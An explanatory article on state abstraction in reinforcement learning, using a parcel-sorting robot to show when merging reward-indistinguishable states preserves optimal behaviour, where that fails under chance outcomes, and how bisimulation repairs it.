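# Treating states as the same when they yield the same rewards, and what is lost when the reward function changes

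## States, rewards and learned representations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called a reward, after each action, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. Any realistic setting contains far more situations than an agent could learn about one at a time, so the agent has to treat some of them as the same. A natural rule is to merge two situations whenever no sequence of actions would ever earn different rewards from them. This makes learning easier because the agent ignores every detail that doesn't affect its reward. But a designer may later change the reward, and details the agent has learned to ignore may then matter.

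### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, define it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. A state describes the agent's situation completely enough to determine the probabilities of what follows each action. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action. The discount factor, gamma (γ), sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent waits for it.

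The Markov assumption is that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Few real environments meet this condition as they stand. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a modeller can usually restore it by adding the last few steps of history to the state. The basic model also assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, covers the harder case in which it does not, as when a camera image of a door could come from many places in a building.

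Reward is the only part of the model that represents a goal. This rests on what Richard Sutton and Michael Littman called the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Abel adopts it as a working assumption and adds that it deserves more philosophical scrutiny than it has received.

### A robot with a parcel

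For example, suppose a robot carries one parcel along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Cells 1 and 5 are bins, and reaching either one ends the episode, which is one run of the task. The parcel is heavy or light and red or blue, independently and with equal odds. Its weight and colour don't change during an episode. The robot has two actions, left and right, each of which always moves it one cell. The discount factor is 0.9.

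Until the episode ends, the robot is in cell 2, 3 or 4. Three cells, two weights and two colours make 12 states, such as "cell 3, heavy, red". The robot's first reward function rewards sorting by weight. The robot gets 1 for a move that brings a heavy parcel into the left bin or a light parcel into the right bin. It gets 0 for every other move, including a move into the wrong bin, which ends the episode.

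### Policies and values

A policy is a rule that picks each action after seeing the current state. "Go left if the parcel is heavy and right if it is light" is a policy for the robot. To compare policies, we need a score for how well each one does, and the usual score is the discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state s under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the expectation of this sum when the agent starts in s and follows π. If the robot starts in cell 4 with a heavy parcel and walks straight to the left bin, it earns 0, then 0, then 1. The last reward comes two steps after the first, so it is discounted twice and the value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

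Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction could go on forever, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. The factor γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues at each step, so γ = 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance of stopping. Murphy illustrates discounting with a five-cell corridor much like the robot's, with a reward at one end only. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the reward from its next move, so it prefers one direction over the other only in the cell beside the goal. With γ = 1, the agent is indifferent to delay, and both directions score the same in the middle cell because it can always move away from the goal and come back. A factor of 0.9 avoids both problems.

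It is often more useful to score actions than states. Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following π from then on. An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. There may be several, but they all share the same values, and their action values form the optimal action-value function, Q*. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

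Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Once the agent has Q*, it can choose well simply by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

For the robot, we can solve the equation by working back from the bins. In cell 2 with a heavy parcel, left pays 1 at once. In cell 3, left pays nothing but leads to cell 2, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Carrying on in this way gives the whole function:

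| Cell | Parcel | Q* of left | Q* of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | heavy | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | heavy | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | heavy | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | light | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | light | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 4 | light | 0.81 | 1 |

Going the wrong way in cell 3 still scores 0.729, because the robot can turn round and loses only two steps. The zeros mark the moves that drop the parcel into the wrong bin. The table has six rows for 12 states because each row applies to both red and blue parcels.

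The agent usually does not know the transition and reward functions, so it has to estimate Q* from experience. Q-learning, a standard method that Abel describes in detail, starts from arbitrary guesses. After each step, it moves the guess for the state and action just tried slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The guesses are guaranteed to converge on Q* only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, which is practical with 12 states but not in most real problems.

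### Policies and fixed action sequences

An action sequence is a list of actions fixed in advance and carried out whatever happens, which control engineers call open-loop control. Acting on a policy, a rule that chooses actions in response to what happens, is closed-loop control. The two are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use "policy" in different ways. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, point out that papers on active inference, a theory that treats planning as a form of statistical inference, often use the word for a distribution over action sequences. Reinforcement learning researchers reserve it for the rule.

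A policy can earn more reward than a fixed sequence of moves when outcomes depend on chance. In an example that Murphy discusses, an agent makes two moves, each up or down. Moving down first guarantees a reward of 20. Moving up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, a second move up gives 30 and a move down gives nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. An agent that must commit to a sequence can expect only 15 if it starts with up, so it starts with down and gets 20. An agent with a policy moves up, observes which state it has reached, and gets 30 every time.

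Replanning after every step, as many planners that use fixed sequences do, would not help here, because the mistake lies in the first move. A planner that scores only fixed sequences rates up below down, so the agent never reaches the states in which looking would have helped. Nuijten and de Vries make the same point with a short route in which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. The route is worth entering only for an agent that can wait to see which passage is open.

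The parcel robot's moves, by contrast, never fail, so once it knows its cell and the parcel's weight, it can predict everything that follows. From cell 4 with a heavy parcel, the sequence "left, left, left" earns 0.81, the same as the best policy. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem "plannable" when policies that react to the state cannot outperform fixed plans. The distinction matters for any rule that compares states by the rewards of action sequences, because those are the rewards an agent could earn without observing the states it reaches.

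### Representations and classes

A representation is a function φ that maps each state s to an internal code φ(s). The agent learns and acts on this code instead of on the state. If φ gives two states the same code, it merges them, and the agent can no longer tell them apart. Vereecken and colleagues, like much of the literature, reserve the word "abstraction" for functions that are allowed to merge states.

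Sharing a code is an equivalence relation. Every state shares a code with itself. If s shares a code with t, then t shares one with s, and if t also shares one with u, so does s. So φ divides the states into classes, with every state in exactly one class. Only this division matters, so a representation that labels its classes with numbers is interchangeable with one that labels them with letters if both group the states in the same way.

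The robot could use many representations. Keeping cell, weight and colour gives 12 classes of one state each. Keeping only cell and weight gives six classes, each containing a red state and the matching blue one. Keeping only cell and colour also gives six classes, each containing a heavy state and a light one. Giving every state the same code produces a single class.

Merging states leaves the robot less to learn. With 12 states and two actions, Q* has 24 entries and there are 2¹², or 4,096, policies that always make the same choice in the same state. Without colour, there are 12 entries and 64 such policies. What the robot learns from a red parcel also applies to a blue one. The reduction in states grows quickly with the size of the problem. Abel and colleagues describe a robot that picks up and places objects, where the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. If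 the parcel robot had to track ten parcels at once, there would be over three million states with colour and 3,072 without.

Merging states also keeps irrelevant details from affecting behaviour. Vereecken and colleagues observe that the skill of opening a door doesn't depend on the door's colour, so an agent that ignores colour can use the skill on a door it has never seen. Abel imagines a hiker walking back to a tent across a river. Clouds shift and a bird flies past, but the hiker needs to distinguish only six places to reach the tent. Abel adds that those six would be entirely insufficient for some other problems.

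Merging states can lower the reward a policy earns, because a policy that reads only the code must behave the same way in every state of a class. Vereecken and colleagues prove this as a general proposition. In the robot example, suppose that the code holds cell and colour but not weight. In cell 3 the robot must then treat heavy and light parcels alike. If it always goes left, it earns 0.9 with heavy parcels and nothing with light ones. The average is 0.45, which is the best any policy on this code can do from that cell, and half of what the robot could earn if the code also held the weight.

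A badly chosen representation can also destroy the Markov property. If the code merges cells 2 and 4 for heavy parcels, going left from the merged class either delivers the parcel or takes the robot to cell 3, depending on where the robot was before. The code no longer determines the probabilities of what happens next, even though the underlying state does. In the terms of *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the merging has introduced partial observability. The agent can't tell from the code which cell it is in, just as someone looking at a picture of a door may not know which door it is.

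A person chose the representation in these examples, but in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, the agent learns it. The part of the network called the encoder turns an input such as a camera image into a code, a much shorter list of numbers, and later layers turn the code into action values or actions. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains that the network's internal features can be seen as a state abstraction and the remaining layers as an approximate value function. The hoped-for benefits are much the same as in the corridor. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists learning from fewer samples and less overfitting to noisy, high-dimensional input. Because a network's codes are lists of real numbers, two states may have nearly the same code rather than exactly the same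 one, so merging becomes a matter of degree.

### The question of colour

When a robot is rewarded for sorting parcels by weight, a parcel's colour affects neither the reward nor how the robot moves, so Q* is the same for a red parcel as for a blue one. A robot that stops representing colour halves the number of states it has to learn about. It may lose nothing as long as the reward depends only on weight, but that needs a proof. The loss may matter if the robot's owner starts rewarding it for sorting by colour.

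## When two states give the same rewards, and why that is enough for choosing actions

The robot can ignore a parcel's colour if a red parcel and a blue one of the same weight, in the same cell, lead to the same rewards. Two states are reward-indistinguishable if every action sequence yields the same rewards in the same order from both. This definition is easiest to apply when nothing happens by chance, as in the parcel corridor.

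### Comparing the rewards of action sequences

In a deterministic environment, taking action a in state s always leads to the same next state. A sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃ started in s therefore always earns the same list of rewards, starting with the reward for a₁ in s, then the reward for a₂ in the state that a₁ led to. States s and t are reward-indistinguishable if every action sequence earns the same list of rewards from both. Vereecken and colleagues call a closely related condition outcome equivalence. They compare "outcomes", which are features of a move such as landing on a green tile, and calculate each task's reward as a weighted sum of these features.

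Reaching a bin ends the episode, so any later actions in a sequence have no state to act on. We can fix this by adding an "ended" state in which every action gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing. From cell 3 with a heavy parcel, "left, left, left" then gives rewards 0, 1, 0, because the robot moves to cell 2, delivers the parcel, and receives 0 in the ended state.

Two sequences are enough to tell apart every combination of cell and weight:

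| Cell | Parcel | Rewards of "left, left, left" | Rewards of "right, right, right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | heavy | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | heavy | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | heavy | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | light | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | light | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | light | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

No two rows are the same, so each of these six combinations is its own class. The ended state gives zero reward for every sequence and also forms its own class. We can leave it out of the count because the robot's actions there don't affect the reward.

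If two states differ only in the parcel's colour, with the same weight and the same cell, any action earns the same reward in both, because colour affects neither the reward nor the robot's movement. The action also leads to two states that again differ only in colour, so the next action earns the same reward in both, and so does every later one. This shows that colour makes no difference to the rewards from any sequence of actions, which checking sequences one at a time could never show because there are infinitely many. The robot's 12 states form six classes, each with one red state and one blue.

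The same idea can serve as a test of a representation. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call a representation reward-predictive if the starting state's code is enough to predict the expected reward after any action sequence. In a deterministic environment, this holds exactly when the representation merges only reward-indistinguishable states. If two states had the same code but gave different rewards for some action sequence, no prediction based on the code could be right for both. Lehnert and Littman's example is a three-by-three grid in which entering the right-hand column gives a reward of 1. Encoding only the column reduces the nine states to three. Starting from the left-hand column, "right, down, right" gives rewards of 0, 0, 1 in both the full grid and the compressed one, where "down" leaves the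 code unchanged.

### Finding the classes

When the number of states is finite, a simple procedure finds the classes without listing every sequence. Engineers use a version of it to simplify digital circuits. *Sequential Logic Simplification*, a University of Cambridge teaching page, describes how to group a machine's states by their outputs and then keep splitting the groups until nothing changes.

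For the robot, the rewards take the place of the outputs. We start by grouping states that have the same immediate reward for each action. Cell 2 with a heavy parcel, where left earns a reward of 1, and cell 4 with a light parcel, where right does, each get their own group. All other states form one large group. Next, we split any group in which the same action leads to different groups. Cell 3 with a heavy parcel leaves the large group because left leads to cell 2 with a heavy parcel, and cell 3 with a light parcel leaves it because right leads to cell 4 with a light parcel. Another round separates cell 4 with a heavy parcel, cell 2 with a light parcel and the ended state from one another. A further round changes nothing, so the procedure stops. States that differ only in being red or blue stay together throughout.

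Each round that changes anything adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states. So with N states, sequences of N − 1 actions are always long enough to reveal any difference in reward, though three actions are enough for the robot.

Vereecken and colleagues compared states by brute force in 660 small grid tasks. Each grid had six cells, up to two obstacles and one goal, and the agent could move in four directions. For each of the 2,544 states, they worked out the results of all 4,096 sequences of six moves. The states fell into 370 classes, and longer sequences did not split them further. Sequences of three moves gave 217 classes, because they cannot reveal a goal four or more moves away. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, so this method quickly becomes impractical.

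### Why the classes are enough

A robot that sees only the class of its state can do as well as one that sees the whole state. To prove this, suppose that s and t are reward-indistinguishable.

Any action sequence has the same discounted sum of rewards from s as from t, whatever the discount factor, because every term in the sum is the same. This includes sequences that never end, since two infinite lists of rewards that match up to every finite point match everywhere. So a sequence that is best from s is also best from t.

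Taking the same action in two states of the same class also leads to states that share a class. Suppose s and t are in the same class, and action a leads from s to s′ and from t to t′. For any action sequence b, the longer sequence "a, then b" earns the same list of rewards from s as from t. Removing the first reward from each list leaves the rewards that b earns from s′ and from t′. These shorter lists match for every b, so s′ and t′ are reward-indistinguishable too.

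This step would fail if we merged states by immediate reward alone. Lehnert and Littman give the example of a chain of three states with a single action. The action leads from the first state to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to itself. It gives a reward of 0 in the first two states and 1 in the third. The first two states have the same immediate reward, but their reward lists are 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1. If a representation merges them, the action sometimes stays in the merged state and sometimes leads to the third state, even though the original task is deterministic.

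With reward-indistinguishable classes, the current class and the action always determine the reward and the next class, so the classes form a smaller MDP. Abel explains that building an MDP from merged states usually requires a weighting, which sets how much each original state counts towards the average reward and transition of its class. Suppose the robot's code holds cell and colour but not weight. The reward for going left from cell 2 is then 0.5 if heavy and light parcels count equally, and 0.9 if heavy parcels make up nine-tenths of the weighting. The weighting makes no difference when, for each action, all the states in a class give the same reward and lead to the same next class.

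So far we have compared fixed action sequences, but the agent will follow a policy. In a deterministic environment, the starting state and a deterministic policy determine every action the agent will take, so the policy earns exactly what that sequence of actions earns. A policy that chooses some actions at random earns an average over several sequences, which can't exceed the best of them. The highest value any policy can reach from s is therefore the value of the best sequence from s, which we already know is the same for t. In the parcel example, this means a policy gains nothing by treating red and blue parcels differently.

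Finally, Q*(s, a) is the immediate reward for a plus the discounted optimal value of the next state. Taking a in s or t gives the same immediate reward and leads to next states in the same class, which have the same optimal value, so Q*(s, a) = Q*(t, a). The agent can therefore pick one action with the highest Q* for each class and take it in every state of that class, and this policy is optimal in the original task.

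The classes are therefore sufficient, meaning the agent can still find an optimal policy after merging states. It can solve the smaller MDP with the Bellman equation or run Q-learning on the classes with the usual convergence guarantee. Each row in the robot's six-row table of Q* values already represented a class.

### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on four assumptions. One is that nothing happens by chance, which allows a fixed plan to match any policy. Vereecken and colleagues prove their version of the result only for plannable problems, which include every deterministic MDP. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent may need a stricter criterion.

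The proof also assumes a single, fixed reward function. Red and blue parcels are reward-indistinguishable only while the robot earns its reward by sorting by weight. If it earned 1 for putting red parcels in the left bin, then going left from cell 2 would earn 1 with a red parcel and 0 with a blue one. Vereecken and colleagues include this condition in their theorem, which requires the weights that turn outcomes into rewards to stay the same. Researchers usually leave it unstated because they present results about merging as true "for any MDP", and an MDP includes a reward function. The proof assumes that the actions and their effects stay fixed too. If the robot gained an action that exchanged red parcels for heavy ones and blue parcels for light ones, colour would affect what it could earn, even if it were still rewarded only for sorting by weight.

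The definition also compares states under all action sequences, including ones that no sensible agent would try. An agent's experience may cover only some of these sequences. If the robot has only ever moved left, it has received no reward with light parcels from any cell. Its experience gives it no reason to distinguish those cells, although they differ in how soon moving right would produce a reward.

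The last assumption is that the rewards are exactly equal. If the rewards from two states under a fixed plan never differ by more than ε, the discounted sums differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε when γ is 0.9. But near-equality does not divide states into classes. With a tolerance of 0.01, a state with reward 1.00 matches one with reward 1.01, which matches one with reward 1.02, but the first and last do not match.

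Errors can also grow when an agent plans with merged states. If the merged states' optimal action values differ by at most ε, Abel's upper limit on the lost value is 2ε times the largest reward, divided by (1 − γ)². For the robot, this is 200ε. A tolerance of 0.01 gives a limit of 2, which is uninformative because the robot can earn at most 1 per episode.

### Five kinds of abstraction

Reward-indistinguishability makes more distinctions between states than the robot needs for choosing actions. Wherever the robot is, it should go left with a heavy parcel and right with a light one. Two classes, one for each weight, are therefore enough for an optimal policy, but the criterion produces six.

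Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, organised earlier proposals for merging states into five kinds. Each kind is defined by what merged states must have in common:

- **One-step model:** the same immediate reward for every action, and the same probability of moving into each class.
- **All action values:** the same Q^π for every action under every policy π.
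- **Optimal action values:** the same Q* for every action.
- **Best action and its value:** the same optimal action, with the same value.
- **Best action:** the same optimal action.

The second condition makes sense only for policies that treat merged states alike. A policy that goes left with red parcels and right with blue ones gives the two colours different values, even though colour does not affect the reward.

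Abel reports Li and colleagues' theorem that an abstraction of any kind in the list also meets the conditions of every kind below it. The conditions therefore loosen down the list, allowing more merging. In a deterministic environment, reward-indistinguishability belongs at the top. We have seen that states in the same class have the same immediate rewards and move into the same classes. Conversely, if merged states share a one-step model, their rewards match at the first action and, by the reasoning we used for the red and blue parcels, at every later action.

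States can share all their action values without being reward-indistinguishable. Suppose every action in one state gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while every action in another gives 0 and leads to a third state, where any action gives 1 and ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, the first two states are both worth 0.9 under every policy, but their reward lists are 0.9 and 0, 1. States can also share their optimal action values but have different action values under worse policies. This happens when a later mistake would lose more reward from one state than from the other, since an optimal policy never makes the mistake.

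*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, gives an example that shows how the lower kinds differ. An agent moves around a small grid and can also change two variables, Counter and Color, which each have d possible settings. Changing Counter always reduces the reward by 1. Changing Color reduces it by 1 plus Color's current setting. The best policy never depends on either variable. Even reward-indistinguishability allows Counter to be dropped, because its setting never affects a reward. Color must be kept, because its setting affects the reward for changing it. A representation that keeps all the optimal action values must also keep Color, since one of those values is for changing Color, even though that action is never useful. A representation that keeps only the best action and its value can drop Color. With d = 10, each grid position has 100 combinations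 of settings in the full task, 10 if the representation keeps all the optimal action values, and one if it keeps only the best action and its value.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent that has the optimal action values can recover the full one-step model if the current code and action also determine the probabilities of the next code. The expected reward is then the action's value minus the discounted value of what comes next. For the robot in cell 3 with a heavy parcel, going left is worth 0.9 and leads to a state worth 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the reward must be 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Predicting the next code is not enough by itself, since a representation that gives every state the same code does this perfectly.

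### What planning and Q-learning guarantee

Walsh and colleagues summarise which kinds of abstraction are safe for an agent that plans and for one that learns. Planning here means computing a policy from a known model of the merged task. The table adds the smallest number of classes that each kind gives for the parcel robot:

| What merged states share | Does planning find an optimal policy? | What happens with Q-learning? | Robot's classes |
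|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy | 6 |
| All action values | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy | 6 |
| Optimal action values | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy | 6 |
| Best action and its value | Yes | May not converge, but the resulting policy is optimal | 6 |
| Best action | Not always | Can converge to a suboptimal policy | 2 |

The robot has six classes in the first four rows because discounting makes the value of the best action depend on the distance to the bin. A grouping of states that preserves this value must therefore also preserve the robot's position.

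When a representation keeps only the best action and its value, the other actions may have different values in the states it merges. In Walsh and colleagues' grid, the estimated value of changing Color is an average over the settings the agent happens to meet. This estimate settles if the agent's behaviour is fixed, but it may never settle if the behaviour keeps changing, because the agent then meets different settings. Either way, the agent can still identify the best action, because an average of values that are all below the best one is also below it. Walsh and colleagues conclude that this kind of abstraction gives the smallest models that still guarantee optimal planning.

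### Why keeping only the best action can fail

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, show with a small example how an agent can go wrong if it keeps only the best action. The agent makes two moves, and rewards are not discounted. One first move gives no reward and leads to a state where either second move gives a reward of 3. The other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where one second move gives 1 and the other gives nothing. The agent should start with the move that gives no reward and collect 3 in total.

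The two later states share a best action, since the move that pays 1 in one of them is as good as any in the other. If the agent merges them, both first moves appear to lead to the same state, so the one that pays 1 immediately looks better by 1, regardless of how the merged states are weighted in the average. The agent takes that move and ends up with 2. Jong and Stone credit the general point to McCallum, who observed in 1995 that the distinctions needed to represent an optimal policy may not be enough to learn it.

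The parcel robot happens to avoid this problem. Suppose it plans with a code that records only the parcel's weight, and counts cells 2, 3 and 4 equally. When the parcel is heavy, each step left seems to have a one-in-three chance of delivering it. The planner values going left at about 0.83 and going right at 0.5. Neither figure is correct for any particular cell, but the robot still goes left.

A small change to the reward can break this. Suppose that a heavy parcel in the right bin earns 0.5 instead of nothing. Left is still the best action everywhere, because even from cell 4 it is worth 0.81. Suppose also that cell 4 has 90% of the weight in the average and the other two cells have 5% each. The planner then computes a value of 0.49 for right and 0.47 for left, so it sends the robot to the wrong bin.

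This also explains an apparent conflict in Abel's account. Abel lists zero value loss for keeping only the best action, but also quotes the theorem that such abstractions do not always preserve the optimal policy. The zero refers to the best policy the agent could express in terms of the code, while the theorem concerns the policy that planning on the merged task would find. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work in such cases. Policy search adjusts the policy directly, so it doesn't have to rely on misleading values.

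Jong and Stone keep the benefits of this kind of merging by limiting where the agent uses it. They test the idea on a simulated taxi with 500 states, each defined by the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination. Before the taxi picks up the passenger, its best action never depends on the destination, although the destination affects the rewards from many action sequences. A statistical test on 25 runs of Q-learning detected this pattern. Jong and Stone then let the agent ignore the destination only inside an option, a routine the agent can choose like a single action. The agent still sees the full state when it decides whether to start the routine, so it can learn to avoid the routine wherever ignoring the destination would reduce its reward.

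## What changes when outcomes are uncertain

The proof that an agent can safely merge reward-indistinguishable states relied on a deterministic environment, where no policy can earn more than the best fixed action sequence. When outcomes depend on chance, the same action sequence can produce different lists of rewards on different runs. We can extend the definition by calling two states reward-indistinguishable if, under every action sequence, each list of rewards is equally likely from both.

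In *Learning Task-relevant Representations for Generalization via Characteristic Functions of Reward Sequence Distributions*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) use this criterion to decide what a representation should keep. They argue that rewards are a good guide because they don't depend on distractions such as a moving background in a camera image. But when outcomes are uncertain, the criterion no longer guarantees that merging states is safe, because it doesn't account for what the agent can see along the way.

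### A counterexample

Suppose an agent has two actions, a and b. From state s, either action yields no reward and leads to t₁ or t₂ with equal probability. In t₁ only a yields a reward of 1, and in t₂ only b does. From another state, s′, either action yields no reward and leads to t′, where each action yields a reward of 1 with probability ½. The episode ends after the second action.

Only the second action in a sequence can give a reward. Starting from s, the agent lands in t₁ or t₂ with equal probability. Action a is rewarded only in t₁ and action b only in t₂, so either is rewarded half the time. Starting from s′, either action is also rewarded half the time. From both states, every sequence therefore gives the rewards 0, 1 with probability ½ and 0, 0 with probability ½, so s and s′ are reward-indistinguishable.

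An agent that can see where it has landed does better from s. It chooses a in t₁ and b in t₂, and always earns the reward of 1. The reward comes on the second move, so s is worth γ. From s′ the agent sees nothing it can use, so s′ is worth only γ/2. The table gives the chance of earning the reward:

| Starting state | Second action is always a | Second action is always b | Agent chooses after seeing the state |
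|---|---|---|---|
| s | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| s′ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

For example, in s, a robot picks up a parcel that may be heavy or light, and can weigh it before choosing a bin. In s′, after the robot chooses a bin, the owner tosses a coin to decide whether the delivery counts. A robot that settles on a bin in advance succeeds half the time in both cases, but weighing the parcel helps only in s.

Two steps of the earlier proof fail here. First, a policy can earn more than any fixed sequence of actions, because its second action from s can depend on where the agent lands. Second, the same action can take two states in one class to states in different classes. Here t₁, t₂ and t′ are in three different classes because they give different rewards for the next action, and s and s′ lead to different classes among these three.

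### What merging the two states costs

To see what is lost, we can add an earlier state, the fork, where action a leads to s and action b leads to s′. Neither action gives a reward at the fork. With γ = 0.9, going to s is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and going to s′ is worth 0.405.

If the agent merges s and s′, both actions at the fork seem to lead to the same place, as in Jong and Stone's example. The agent values them equally, so it may choose b and get only half the reward it could have. If b also gives a reward of 0.01 at the fork, the agent always prefers b and ends up with 0.415 instead of 0.81. Q-learning on the merged classes leads to the same mistake, but policy search could still find the better action because the fork has its own code.

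The example also contradicts a theorem that Yang and colleagues state for environments with chance. Suppose a representation is enough to predict the distribution of the next T rewards under any action sequence. According to the theorem, the optimal value of a state exceeds the value computed from its code by at most 2γᵀr̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is a limit on the size of any reward. A representation that merges only s and s′ meets the condition for every T, so the difference would have to be zero for both states. But the merged class has a single value, which can't equal both 0.9 and 0.45, so the theorem needs a further condition.

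### Expected rewards and reward distributions

A weaker test compares only the expected reward at each step. Lehnert and Littman require a reward-predictive representation to pass this test, and they use a five-state example to show how it differs from comparing distributions. From state A, the agent moves to C, which gives a reward of 0.5 at every later step. From state B, it moves with equal probability to D or E, one of which gives a reward of 1 at every later step and the other 0. The expected rewards from both A and B are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and so on, but the reward sequence 0, 1, 1 and so on occurs half the time from B and never from A.

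A and B are equally good for an agent that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. With γ = 0.9, both are worth 4.5. In general, if two states have the same expected rewards under an action sequence, that sequence has the same value from both, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The full distribution of rewards matters when the designer also cares about risk. For example, a robot that needs a steady income to pay for its electricity would do better in A.

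Comparing full distributions does not fix the problem with s and s′, since they pass both tests. The agent needs to compare the states it may reach as well as the rewards it may earn.

### Bisimulation

Bisimulation adds this missing comparison. In the standard definition, which *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) sets out, a grouping of states into classes is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class meet two conditions for every action a:

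R(s, a) = R(t, a)

Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | t, a) for every class C, where both sums run over the states u in C

This is the "one-step model" condition at the top of Li and colleagues' list, which requires states in the same class to have the same immediate reward and the same probability of entering each class. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class.

The definition works as a consistency check on a proposed grouping of states, so it isn't circular even though it refers to the classes it defines. Keeping every state separate always passes the check, while merging all the states passes only if each action yields the same reward in every state. There is always one passing grouping that merges the most states, and its classes are the bisimulation classes.

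David Park and Robin Milner developed the idea in computer science around 1980 to compare programs that run at the same time. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended it to systems with probabilities in 1991. Thomas Dean and Robert Givan applied it to decision problems in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997), which gives an algorithm for building the smallest equivalent MDP. Two systems are called bisimilar because each can simulate the other. *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020) traces a similar notion for Markov chains, called lumpability, to a classic textbook by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell.

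The states s and s′ fail the check. Action a yields a reward of 1 in t₁, 0 in t₂ and ½ on average in t′, so these three states must be in different classes. The agent always enters the class of t′ from s′ but never from s.

When the robot is sorting by weight, it can still ignore colour even if its moves are unreliable. Suppose each move fails one time in ten and leaves the robot where it was, and we group states by cell and weight. From cell 3 with a heavy parcel, moving left leads to the class "cell 2, heavy" with probability 0.9 and back to "cell 3, heavy" with probability 0.1, whether the parcel is red or blue. The same holds for the other cells, and colour never affects the immediate reward.

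We can find the classes with the splitting procedure from the deterministic case, except that we now split a group whenever two of its members have different probabilities of moving into some group under the same action. In the example with the fork, grouping by immediate reward first separates t₁, t₂ and t′ from the rest. The next round separates s and s′ from each other and from the remaining states. A third round separates the fork from the ended state, which leaves each of the seven states in its own class.

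### How bisimulation repairs the proof

To prove that bisimilar states have the same optimal value, we can use value iteration, a standard way of computing optimal values. It starts with V₀ = 0 for every state and repeatedly applies the following update, in which the maximum is over actions and the sum is over next states u:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(u | s, a) Vₙ(u)]

All the estimates start at zero, so they are equal within each class. Suppose they are still equal within each class after n rounds. Grouping the next states by class then shows that the expected estimate of the next state depends only on the probability of entering each class. Bisimilar states have the same probabilities and the same immediate rewards, so their estimates are also equal after round n + 1. Since this holds at every round and the estimates converge to the optimal values V*, bisimilar states also have the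 same optimal value.

The same reasoning shows that Q*(s, a) = Q*(t, a) for every action a when s and t are bisimilar, so the classes are sufficient, as in the deterministic case. In this proof, the agent takes the best action at every step in whichever state it has reached, instead of following a fixed action sequence as in the deterministic proof. The result therefore covers agents that respond to what they see.

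Bisimilar states also have equal expected rewards under every action sequence. If we require the distributions of immediate rewards to match, not just their averages, the states have equal reward distributions too. The converse held in the deterministic case but is false here, as s and s′ show.

Bisimulation sometimes separates states unnecessarily. In Lehnert and Littman's example, states A and B are not bisimilar because they lead to states with different rewards, but an agent that maximises expected reward would lose nothing by merging them.

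### Codes that hide a difference

Lehnert and Littman show that the form of the code affects whether a representation respects bisimulation. They consider representations from which a linear model can predict both the expected reward and the average next code. A one-hot code is a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the class. With one-hot codes, the average next code lists the probability of entering each class. They prove that if the reward and next-code predictions are both exact, a one-hot representation merges only bisimilar states.

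When codes can be arbitrary real numbers, their average can hide the difference between A and B. In the example, C's code is exactly halfway between those of D and E. The average next code is therefore the same from A as from B, so the model makes no errors even though the representation merges A and B.

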